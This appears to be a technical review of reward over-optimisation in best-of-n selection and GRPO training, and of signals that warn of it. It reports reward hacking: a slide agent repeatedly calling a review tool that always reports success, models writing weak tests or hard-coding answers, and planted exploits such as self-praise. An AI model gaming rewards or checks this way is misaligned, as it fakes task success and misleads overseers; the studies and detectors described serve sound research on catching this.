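Researchers can remove the effects of training by generating a pool of responses once and varying only how many are available to the scorer. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui and colleagues used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt, each known to be correct or incorrect. They paired 13 reward models with five tasks, giving 65 combinations.

The top eighth of responses by proxy score were correct more often than the average response in 59 of the 65 combinations. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

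| Reward model on MBPP+ | Best number of candidates | Fall in correctness from there to 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |

With four of these models, choosing at random would have been better than any selection. The top-ranked wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to describe what the function does, but less likely to include examples or checks.

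The failures also depended on which model had written the programs. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, those that Eurus-7B scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average, but among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, they were correct 12.7 points less often. A reward model that works well at the start of fine-tuning could therefore become harmful as the policy's responses change.

Gui and colleagues report correctness but not proxy rewards. However, because the pool of responses was fixed, the gap between the best response's reward and the average candidate reward could only widen or stay level as the number of candidates grew. This holds both for the combinations where selection helped and for those where it did harm.

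A second experiment used 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, all written by one model. When Tulu-3 8B, a reward model, was given both the question and the answer, correctness peaked at 64 candidates, with no statistically clear decline afterwards. When it was given only the answer, correctness peaked at 4 candidates, then fell 5.97 percentage points by 256.

The change in conversation format, rather than the missing question, may have caused much of the decline in the answer-only version. In that version, the researchers had presented the answer as if a user had written it. When they restored the usual format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the clear decline disappeared. It had been the only clear decline among the 16 combinations of task, reward model and format in the original experiment.

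Gui and colleagues also tested whether capping the number of candidates would limit the damage. They used half of the prompts in the public collection to check whether the highest-scoring responses were correct less often than average. If so, they picked the number of candidates that worked best on that half and tested it on the other half. Otherwise they kept all 32. Compared with always using 32, this cap raised correctness by 9.2 points in the six failing combinations, but by only 0.85 points across all 65.

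They then compared measures for predicting where a cap would help. The measure of correctness among top-ranked responses had an AUC of 0.983, meaning it ranked a case where the cap helped above one where it didn't 98.3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972. The spread of the highest proxy scores, which can be calculated without information about correctness, had an AUC of 0.355, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Of the measures they tested, this spread is the closest to the gap between best and average reward.

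Failures are sometimes more common. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model and used an older OpenAssistant reward model to pick among them. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Gui and colleagues had found no clear decline on GSM8K with up to 256 candidates, but they used different reward models and a different policy.

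Yu and colleagues reduced the decline by subtracting a penalty from the reward of unusual responses. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and used its prediction error to measure how unusual a new response was. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.1% at 512 candidates. Here too, the original proxy rewards would not have shown the turning point.

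### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* (Khattar and colleagues) applies the same design to robot control. The policy proposes N short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicts the outcome of each. The robot carries out the sequence with the best predicted score for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to the simulator, then scored each chosen sequence again with an accurate version.

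In two groups of tests, the simulator misjudged the positions of objects:

| Task | N | Predicted reward | Accurate reward | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a frying pan | 5 → 75 | 0.119 → 0.196 | 0.0036 → −0.0014 | 10% → 0% |
| Avoiding obstacles | 30 → 75 | 0.182 → 0.202 | 0.0229 → 0.0217 | 32% → 20% |

In both examples, the best-response reward (the predicted reward of the chosen sequence) rose while the results got worse. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and the frying pan figures come from only ten attempts per setting. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. With the accurate simulator, safe completion reached 49.8%.

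The paper reports the typical spread of predicted reward within a set of 75 candidates, but not the average. The spread was 0.110 when the simulator's error was in positions, and between 0.023 and 0.025 when the error was in how strongly the robot arm would respond to commands. The position error also had the lowest rate of safe completion, at 44.5%, compared with 48.7% and 47.8% for the other two errors. This is some support for treating a wide spread as a warning, though the comparison covers only three artificial errors.

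In some tests where the simulated arm responded too strongly, the predicted reward of the chosen movements and the results both fell when the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. With a fixed pool of responses, the best-response reward can't fall as candidates are added. But a robot's choice affects its position for the next one, so a poor early choice can leave it with worse options later and lower the best-response reward, even with more candidates.

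## Runs in which the candidates became alike

When every response to a prompt gets the same score, the gap between best and average reward is zero, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from the rewards. This can happen even when the responses differ. For example, a checker that marks only the final answer gives eight different correct solutions the same score.

### How GRPO uses the spread

GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that response:

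$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the candidate set, s is the within-prompt spread, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The four rewards 3.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6 have a mean of 1.5. Their spread is 0.97 if the squared deviations are averaged over n, as is common in papers on GRPO, or 1.12, as given earlier, if they are averaged over n − 1. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by 0.97 gives advantages of 1.65, −0.10, −0.62 and −0.93. For the top response, this difference is the gap, 1.6. Doubling all the rewards doubles both the gap and the spread but leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO would train the model in the same way.

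The table applies the formula to four sets of eight responses, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

| Candidate set | Best | Average | Gap | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Seven correct | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| One correct | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| All wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

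The gap between best and average reward is zero both when the model has mastered a problem and when it can't solve it at all, so a developer needs the average to tell which is true. If responses can fool the checker, even an average of 1 doesn't show that the model has mastered the problem, because all eight responses might be exploits.

The two middle sets have very different gaps but give GRPO equally strong signals. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared advantages in a set add up to almost exactly n unless the spread is close to zero. The sum is therefore 8 in both middle rows and 0 in the other two.

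If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all n responses score the same is $p^n + (1-p)^n$. With eight responses, this is 43% for a problem the model solves either 10% or 90% of the time. With 32 responses, it falls to about 3%. The share of prompts with a zero gap therefore depends on the number of candidates and the difficulty of the prompts, as well as on the state of the model.

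### How often the scores are equal

He and colleagues measured this share while training models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 maths problems of medium difficulty. With eight responses per problem, the share ranged from 28% of sets for the largest model to 45% for the smallest. For a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, 24.8% of sets were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct.

They also compared 245 training set-ups and found that the share of equal-score sets in the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Final accuracy was about 3 points lower for each 10-percentage-point increase in that share. But the set-ups differed in model size and problem difficulty, and a small model trained on hard problems would produce many all-wrong sets and end with low accuracy anyway. So the correlation doesn't show how much the missing signal reduced accuracy.

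An experiment by He and colleagues with the 1.5-billion-parameter model is more informative. When all the responses in a set had the same score, they added a few invented rewards before calculating the set's mean and spread. In an all-wrong set, the invented rewards were slightly positive, so the real responses fell below the mean and became less likely. In an all-correct set, the invented rewards were lower than 1, so the real responses became more likely. Adding them only to the all-wrong sets raised accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, from 58.6% to 63.2%. Adding them only to the all-correct sets raised it to 60.8%, and adding them to both raised it to 67.2%. The gap between best and average reward is zero in both kinds of set, but the model gained more from the all-wrong ones.

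Equal scores can become more common as training proceeds. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a phone. The share of responses with an advantage within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% near the start to 48% later in training. They attribute this partly to the model becoming more predictable and partly to the scoring. A tap can earn partial credit for landing near the right place, but pressing the back button is usually scored as right or wrong. They also note that when all the scores in a set are equal, only the KL penalty in the objective still has an effect. Training on that prompt then pulls the model back towards its starting point.

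### Nearly equal scores

A gap of almost zero can have the opposite effect from a gap of exactly zero. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained models on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The model earned 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a small bonus when its predictions of what it would see next improved.

Suppose four attempts all fail, with bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. The gap is only 0.03, but dividing by the spread turns the bonuses into advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training therefore rewards good predictions as strongly as it would reward success in a set where one attempt had completed the task. Making the bonus ten times smaller wouldn't help, because the spread would shrink by the same factor. (Wang's software compares individual steps of the game instead of whole attempts, but the scaling works in the same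 way.)

Wang tested three bonus sizes, the largest ten times the smallest, and success fell to 1% or less with each. The models completed almost nothing, though their predictions were almost perfect, because a player who does very little can easily predict what comes next. When Wang removed only the division by the spread, success returned to its level in training without the bonus.

### The agent that stopped making slides

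A small bonus also contributed to the collapse of the slide-making agent in *Learning to Present*. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps to research, plan and build presentations with 14 tools. The training reward was −2 for output the software couldn't read, −1 for a failed tool call, and positive for a successful action. GRPO compared only two responses per prompt, with no KL penalty.

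The table shows the average and maximum rewards the paper reports for successive stages of the run, and the difference between them. The last column shows the quality of complete presentations, from 0 to 1, at the two checkpoints the researchers tested in this period.

| Training steps | Average reward | Maximum reward | Difference | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −0.750 | 0.20 | |
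| 50–99 | −0.953 | −0.750 | 0.20 | |
| 100–149 | −0.933 | −0.625 | 0.31 | |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | −0.250 | 0.41 | |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | −0.188 | 0.41 | 0.724 at step 200 |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | −0.063 | 0.31 | |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | 0.000 | 0.24 | 0 at step 300 |
| 350–399 | −0.125 | 0.000 | 0.13 | |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | 0.000 | 0.11 | |

The difference was largest around the best checkpoint, which scored well above the untuned model's 0.544. It then narrowed as the agent stopped making slides. But the difference was 0.31 both just before the agent improved rapidly and just before it failed completely. At steps 300–349, the difference was close to its starting value. The average reward was no better a guide, because it rose throughout the collapse.

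The maximum in this table is probably not a best-response reward, though the paper doesn't define it. With two responses per prompt, the average reward must lie halfway between the average for the better responses and the average for the worse ones. At steps 300–349, the reported minimum is −0.688 and the maximum is 0, which would put the average at −0.344, but the reported average is −0.238.

The reported minimum at the start, −1.188, can't be the score of a single response either, because failures score −1 or −2. Allowing for rounding, all the minima and maxima are multiples of one sixteenth, as means of 16 whole-number scores would be. The maximum is most likely the highest batch average in each 50-step period, much like the "max" that Trinity-RFT logs.

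In that case, the difference mostly measures how much the batch average varied over 50 steps. The average was rising fast around steps 150–199, which would widen the difference even if the two responses to each prompt always scored the same. The widening is therefore weak evidence about the within-checkpoint gap. The later narrowing is stronger evidence, because if no response scored above 0 at steps 400–449, the true gap can't have exceeded 0.105, the distance from the average to 0.

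The agent exploited a tool for reviewing the slides, which always reported success, even when there were no slides. Each successful call earned a bonus of 0.01, while calls to the tools that did useful work could fail and reduce the reward. At step 300, the agent took two useful actions and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000 it reviewed an empty presentation on all 35 turns, for a total reward of 0.35.

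The researchers describe one of their own readings as "a misleading diagnostic". The rewards still varied a lot around step 300, which the researchers first took as a sign of healthy diversity. Tests of the checkpoint showed that the variation came from leftover behaviour of the original model.

Such variation can make matters worse. Suppose 24% of responses fail and score −1, while the rest call the review tool and score 0. The average is −0.24, about the same as at steps 300–349, and the gap for pairs of responses is 0.18. Whenever a pair contains one response of each kind, GRPO gives the review call an advantage of +1 and the failure −1, so the remaining variation speeds up the collapse, even though the gap could look like room for improvement.

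With only two responses, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal or nearly equal, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 1. The researchers blame this effect, the bonus and the missing KL penalty, but they didn't test the three causes separately. They suggest stopping future runs when the reward levels off. In this run that would have been too late, because the average reward was still rising quickly at step 300, when quality had already reached zero.

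### What a reward plateau can mean

The slide agent's reward levelled off because nearly all its responses had become review calls. Reward also levels off when a model has learned as much as it can from a task. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical model of the average reward and then looked for measurements that could distinguish between the possible causes of a plateau.

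They treat the average reward as a weight on a damped spring, which moves towards a resting point. One version of the model gives the reward at step t as

$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1+\omega t)e^{-\omega t},$$

where $R_0$ is the initial reward, $R_\infty$ is the plateau and ω sets the speed. The curve starts slowly, rises fastest at t = 1/ω and then flattens. It fitted the training rewards of three small models on GSM8K well, accounting for at least 91% of the variation. A good fit doesn't explain the plateau, though, since reward could follow the same curve towards an exploit.

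Ghosh and colleagues therefore track four possible problems separately. They ran each model with 4 and with 16 responses per prompt.

| Possible problem | What they measure | Warning pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains don't carry over to new prompts | Progress in training and held-out reward | Held-out reward lags behind | Two of the three models, with 4 responses |
| Rewards give no learning signal | Share of prompts with equal scores | Share rises | Clearest in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat |
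| Policy concentrates on a few responses | Entropy and KL divergence | Entropy falls while KL divergence rises | Strongest in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat |
| Training becomes unstable | Size of the updates | Sudden spikes or exponential growth | None |

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. Ghosh and colleagues consider a fall in entropy more worrying if it comes before the reward levels off, because the policy is losing variety while it still has something to learn. If KL divergence rises but entropy stays steady, the policy has changed without becoming narrower.

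They call the first problem reward hacking, but it is closer to overfitting, because an exploit that also works on new problems would raise both rewards.

The second measurement, the share of equal scores, can also rise when the responses remain varied. Ghosh and colleagues interpret an increase as a sign that the policy is settling on fewer responses. But a model that solves every problem 90% of the time will get all four answers right on 66% of prompts, however varied its solutions are. Counting the all-correct and all-wrong sets separately, as He and colleagues did, would make the share much easier to interpret.

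### One attempt against many

The effect of lost variety is easiest to study on tasks with checkable answers, where pass@1 and pass@k serve as the average and best rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. They generated n responses per problem, of which c were correct, and estimated pass@k with the pass/fail version of the earlier best-of-n formula:

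$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With two correct answers among eight, for example, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four are all wrong, so pass@4 is 79%.

The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

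Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model during GRPO training. The table shows its results on held-out competition problems from Omni-MATH. The last column compares the current pass@1 with the starting model's pass@256 of 69.1%.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Within-checkpoint gap | Distance from starting pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 points | 58.9 points |
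| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 43.2 points | 44.0 points |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 39.5 points | 42.0 points |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 35.6 points | 40.8 points |

The gap narrowed by 15.7 points in the first 150 steps, and 14.9 of those points came from better single answers. It narrowed by another 7.6 points in the next 300 steps, but more than half of this came from the fall in pass@256.

The starting model's pass@256 is fixed in the last column, so the distance shrinks only when single answers improve. Yue and colleagues call this measure the sampling efficiency gap and use it to compare training algorithms. It resembles the training-best shortfall but uses the same prompts for both models.

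Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' advantage. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model answered correctly. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar on programming problems, which are much harder to pass by guessing.

Lower randomness explains only part of the trained model's lower pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised that model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, its pass@k improved slightly but was still lower than the original's. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, so a KL penalty doesn't necessarily preserve variety.

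### Closing the gap without an exploit

A model can lose variety even when every reward it receives is correct. Suppose it has two methods, algebra and drawing diagrams. Algebra solves 80% of problems, and diagrams solve only the other 20%. If the model picks each method half the time, pass@1 is 50% and pass@256 is almost 100%.

Algebra earns more reward on average, so training might raise its share to 99.9%. Pass@1 then rises to 80%, but pass@256 falls to 85%, because the model draws diagrams so rarely that 256 attempts often include none. The gap between best and average reward shrinks from 50 points to about 5, while the proxy reward remains correct throughout.

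Liu (2026) proves a general version of this result in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. In Liu's model, training shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies, which the policy uses in the same proportions for every prompt. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain prompts, any change that raises pass@1 lowers success on at least one prompt, because the probabilities must add up to 100% and some strategy therefore becomes less common.

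Even when each strategy is the best on some prompt, shifting probability between strategies can raise average success without lowering it on any prompt. In Liu's example, each of the first two strategies always solves its own prompt, solves the other's 90% of the time, and solves a third prompt half the time. A third strategy solves the first two prompts 96% of the time and always solves the third. Moving probability from the first two strategies to the third, in the right proportions, has this effect.

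Liu proves that the original model will overtake the trained one at large k if the trained model has lost success on some prompts and the hardest prompts depend only on strategies with below-average success. The first condition alone doesn't guarantee this.

Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning can't expand what a model can solve without giving something up depends on the assumptions that training never creates or improves a strategy and that the model can't learn which strategy suits which prompt. A model that learned to use algebra on algebra problems and diagrams on the rest would improve on both. Liu also shows that success never falls in an idealised case where each prompt has its own policy.

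### Does the model learn anything new?

Yue and colleagues took the fall in pass@256 as evidence that current reinforcement learning makes models more reliable without teaching them new reasoning. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In one group of programming problems, the trained model failed on four that the original had solved and solved one that the original had not. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could reverse the result.

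Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that pass@256 falls but dispute what this means. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes through its data. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Nearly all the narrowing of the gap between the two scores therefore came from a loss of variety in the model's answers.

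Their explanation starts with which problems the model is trained on. If one of eight responses is correct, the success rate is probably near 1 in 8. At exactly that rate, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost 100%. More training on the problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's responses less varied and so harm other problems. Only problems with no correct response leave much room to raise pass@256, and GRPO gets no training signal from these all-wrong sets.

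Chen and colleagues then tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some were solved during training, but a larger number that the original model had solved no longer were, so the total number of solved problems fell. Part of this change must be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and may then succeed in the next test without having learned anything.

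A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight responses were wrong, using a method that makes wrong responses less likely even then. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on the harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

The two papers show that a fall in pass@256 is a real loss, but the total can hide new successes. How much reinforcement learning can add is less clear. Chen and colleagues used their finding to design a method that focuses training on problems with few or no successes. It raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, another small set of competition problems, but by at most 0.4 points on three larger benchmarks. They tested it only on models of about this size and with one set of training problems.

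Keeping variety can lower pass@1. On OlympiadBench, one of the larger benchmarks, the new method kept pass@256 at the original model's 78.5% but reached a pass@1 of 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the right balance depends on the problem, because easy prompts benefit when the model concentrates on its best answers, while prompts at the edge of its ability need variety. Stopping training earlier also helps. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues on Minerva, stopping after 5 passes instead of 20 lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0% but raised pass@256 from 77.9% to 79.4%, recovering half of the pass@256 lost in training.

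## Tests of early-warning signals

Researchers can test a warning signal on fine-tuning runs whose outcome they already know. No published study appears to have done this for the gap between best and average reward, although a short literature search could have missed one. Tests of other signals suggest what might work and how strong the evidence would need to be.

### What a warning has to do

A good warning signal appears before true quality peaks. It appears in most runs that over-optimise and in few healthy ones. It also works on runs that its designers did not use to set the threshold. This last test is needed because, with enough tuning, almost any signal can separate a few runs whose outcomes are already known.

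A signal's recall is the share of over-optimising runs in which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs in which it does. Its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, which also depends on how common over-optimisation is. Suppose a signal has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If half of all runs over-optimise, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one run in twenty does, 32% are.

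*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) shows how to measure a warning signal's timing, though for a different problem, misalignment caused by supervised fine-tuning. The alarm goes off when a statistical model predicts that the rate of misaligned behaviour has reached 6%. The lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm until the measured rate reaches 6%. The results on held-out data show that a signal can be accurate without giving any advance warning. The false-positive rate was only 2.0%, but the median lead time was zero. The alarm came early in 4 runs, on time in 16 and late in 4.

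It isn't clear whether a wide or a narrow gap between best and average reward should trigger a warning, since an exploit can first widen the gap and then close it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* notes that responses to the same prompt grow alike late in training, so a narrow gap could also trigger a warning in long, healthy runs.

### Signals that need no second scorer

A threshold on the proxy reward doesn't seem to work as an early warning of over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested a method that held the proxy reward near a fixed level, but the gold reward kept changing. The same proxy reward therefore corresponded to different levels of true quality at different times.

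The paper also counted how many tokens in each response fell outside the range of text for which the reward model should be reliable. This count rose sharply when conventional methods over-optimised.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measured something similar inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector that is meant to keep only information relevant to human preferences. They first calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors for the starting model's responses. The distance D of a new response with vector s is then given by

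$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu).$$

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives deviations more weight in directions where the starting model's responses hardly vary. If those responses are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. Miao and colleagues count a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting model's responses would be expected to lie that far out. Their signal is the share of outliers among the policy's current responses.

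With four language models, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in the runs that went wrong. Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as exploits because they were overcautious, off-target or repetitive were consistently outliers. However, outliers did not reliably indicate exploits in a standard reward model's internal space, so the method needs a specially trained reward model. To use it as an alarm, a developer would also have to choose a threshold and count how many healthy runs cross it.

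The policy's behaviour may change before its reward does. In four runs described in *What Broke & Why*, the number of turns the model took per attempt spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. The guide suggests treating a rise to one and a half times the usual number as a warning, though developers can choose the exact multiplier. But this signal is for falling reward, and in over-optimisation the reward may never fall. Even a plateau in reward can come too late to serve as a warning, as it did for the slide-making agent.

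### Stopping when an outside evaluation falls

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports precision, recall and false alarms for several stopping rules. The paper's own rule periodically tests the policy on an outside evaluation, such as a benchmark, and stops the run after the score falls twice in a row. The table compares this rule with stopping when the training loss levels off, and with stopping every reinforcement learning run 65% of the way through.

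| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation falls twice in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Zhang and colleagues simulated all the jobs, generating the training curves from formulas. In about 60% of the reinforcement learning jobs, quality peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declines. In the rest it keeps rising, apart from random noise. The simulated loss levels off at about the same time in both kinds of job, and the simulated reward is just the loss rescaled, so a rule based on either could hardly have told them apart. Because the simulation assumes that loss and reward curves are uninformative, the results don't show that they are uninformative in real training. Zhang and colleagues describe testing on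 real training records as the main missing step.

EvalStop's false-alarm rate of 1.5% also seems to include jobs that used simpler kinds of fine-tuning, which made up a fifth of the workload. A rule that stops every reinforcement learning job has a false-alarm rate of 64.5%, but its rate would be 100% if only reinforcement learning jobs were counted. If all of EvalStop's false alarms came from healthy reinforcement learning jobs, its rate among those jobs would be about 2.4%.

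The simulation is more informative about how noise affects the rule. In a bad run, the quality score falls by 0.10 to 0.30 after its peak. When the noise in each evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule's precision was 91.3% and its recall was 88.9%. When the standard deviation was 0.12, precision fell to 81.1% and recall to 69.6%, and the false-alarm rate rose to 14.0%.

Results may be worse on real runs, because healthy runs often level off. If true quality is constant and the noise is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. Over six evaluations, about as many as EvalStop makes per job, the chance of at least two falls in a row is 52%. A developer should therefore look for a fall that is large compared with the noise.

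EvalStop cannot warn before the peak, because its warning requires two falls. This delay mostly just wastes computing if the developer has saved earlier checkpoints and can go back to the best one, as EvalStop does. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24.1% of the planned computing, but evaluating after every 30% saved only 0.7%, because there was rarely time for two falls before the job ended.

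### Comparing the proxy with true answers

The legal-reasoning study, *Better Call Reward*, proposes two measures that compare the proxy reward with true answers during training. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not the answer was right. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

The first measure is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over a moving window of 128 responses. This is a sensible thing to watch, given that the covariance of the two determines, in theory, whether true quality rises or falls. The second is the Regret Gap,

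$$G_t = (p_t - p_0) - \alpha\,(q_t - q_0),$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the smoothed proxy and true rewards at time t. The factor α is the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the true reward, both calculated over the first 10% of training. It estimates how much proxy reward normally comes with one point of true reward, so the Regret Gap is the rise in proxy reward that improved answers don't explain.

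The correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. Even if the two rewards were unrelated, a sample of 128 independent responses would typically give a correlation of about 0.09 in either direction. The Regret Gap rose unevenly and ended at 1.097. Both measures thus indicated that the proxy had little to do with correct answers. But the correlation was near zero from early on, so it was a sign of a bad proxy rather than of a good one starting to fail.

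The Regret Gap also relies on the proxy and true rewards rising together during the first 10% of training. In this run, held-out accuracy was already falling by then, while the proxy reward was rising. If the training rewards showed the same pattern, α would be negative, and a further fall in true reward would make the Regret Gap smaller.

Another problem is that the true reward barely fell during the collapse. Accuracy on the test questions fell 43 points, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses had grown to fill the length limit, which may have cut off the answer at the end. A response without an answer scores 0, about the same as random guessing between yes and no, so the average true reward on these questions would have fallen only from 0.10 to about 0.04. Counting the responses that contained an answer would have revealed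 the problem without using the correct answers.

The researchers calculated both measures for a single run, after it had ended, so they have no false-alarm rate and no test on other runs. They also measured how lawyerly a response looks, using the same features as the proxy. Training pushed this third measure close to its maximum, where it no longer distinguished good responses from bad. The researchers conclude that a diagnostic must be independent of the proxy it monitors, a requirement that the gap between best and average reward does not meet.

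### Finding an exploit in the responses

The text of the responses can reveal an exploit that doesn't show in the scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on planted exploits. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a language model judge, adding 0.5 to the reward of any response with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They used the judge's score without this bonus as a proxy for true quality.

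The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Wang and colleagues counted exploitation as starting at the first step where the average bonus was large enough and the feature was common enough among the highest-scoring responses. It started between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run.

They then gave several detectors the responses from these six runs, but not the scores that excluded the bonus. One detector was an AI agent designed to compare early and late responses, propose an exploit and search for the step at which it took hold. Others were general-purpose coding agents. The simplest was a fixed monitor, a language model that read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

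| Detector | Exploits found | Average error in the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent (two versions) | 6 of 6 | 20 and 28 steps |
| General-purpose coding agents (four versions) | 6 of 6 | 33 to 70 steps |
| Fixed monitor without proxy scores | 3 of 6 | 72 steps |
| Fixed monitor with proxy scores | 3 of 6 | 100 steps |

The averages for the fixed monitors cover only the three runs in which they found an exploit. Adding the proxy scores didn't help them find more. In one run, both versions of the specialised agent identified repeated use of the word "empower", which would be hard to recognise as an exploit from a single response.

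The agents had the complete logs, so they identified the onset afterwards rather than warning of it during the run. Every run in the comparison contained an exploit, so the results don't show how often the agents would falsely report one in a run without any.

### Forecasting an exploit before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before a run started, when an exploit would become widespread. They trained models on programming problems with known loopholes. A model could pass by writing its own weak tests in one version, and by hard-coding the answers to the prompt's examples in the other. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half the responses exploited the loophole.

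Their dataset contains 325 runs with 33 different training set-ups. Models that exploited the loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. Sampling more responses per prompt or starting with the easiest problems could make the onset earlier. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, timing also depended on whether the rewarded feature tended to appear in good responses. Features that were about as common in good responses as in bad ones took hold by step 116, while self-praise, which was less common in good responses, took more than 450 steps.

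SimHack simulates training without running the language model. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and any other response. At each step, it draws a set of outcomes, compares their rewards as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities. An exploit on one prompt can make exploits on other prompts more likely, by amounts learned from real runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model in eight set-ups that were not used for fitting. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, so the simulator was good at predicting which set-ups would fail sooner. In one set-up the error was exactly zero, probably because the exploit never took over and they recorded the last step as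 the onset. Without that set-up, the average error is 12.9%.

Real runs were less reliable predictors. Deng and colleagues used five runs of a set-up to predict the median onset of five others, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Runs with identical settings can therefore go wrong at quite different times, and a threshold that gave good warning in one run may give it too late in the next.

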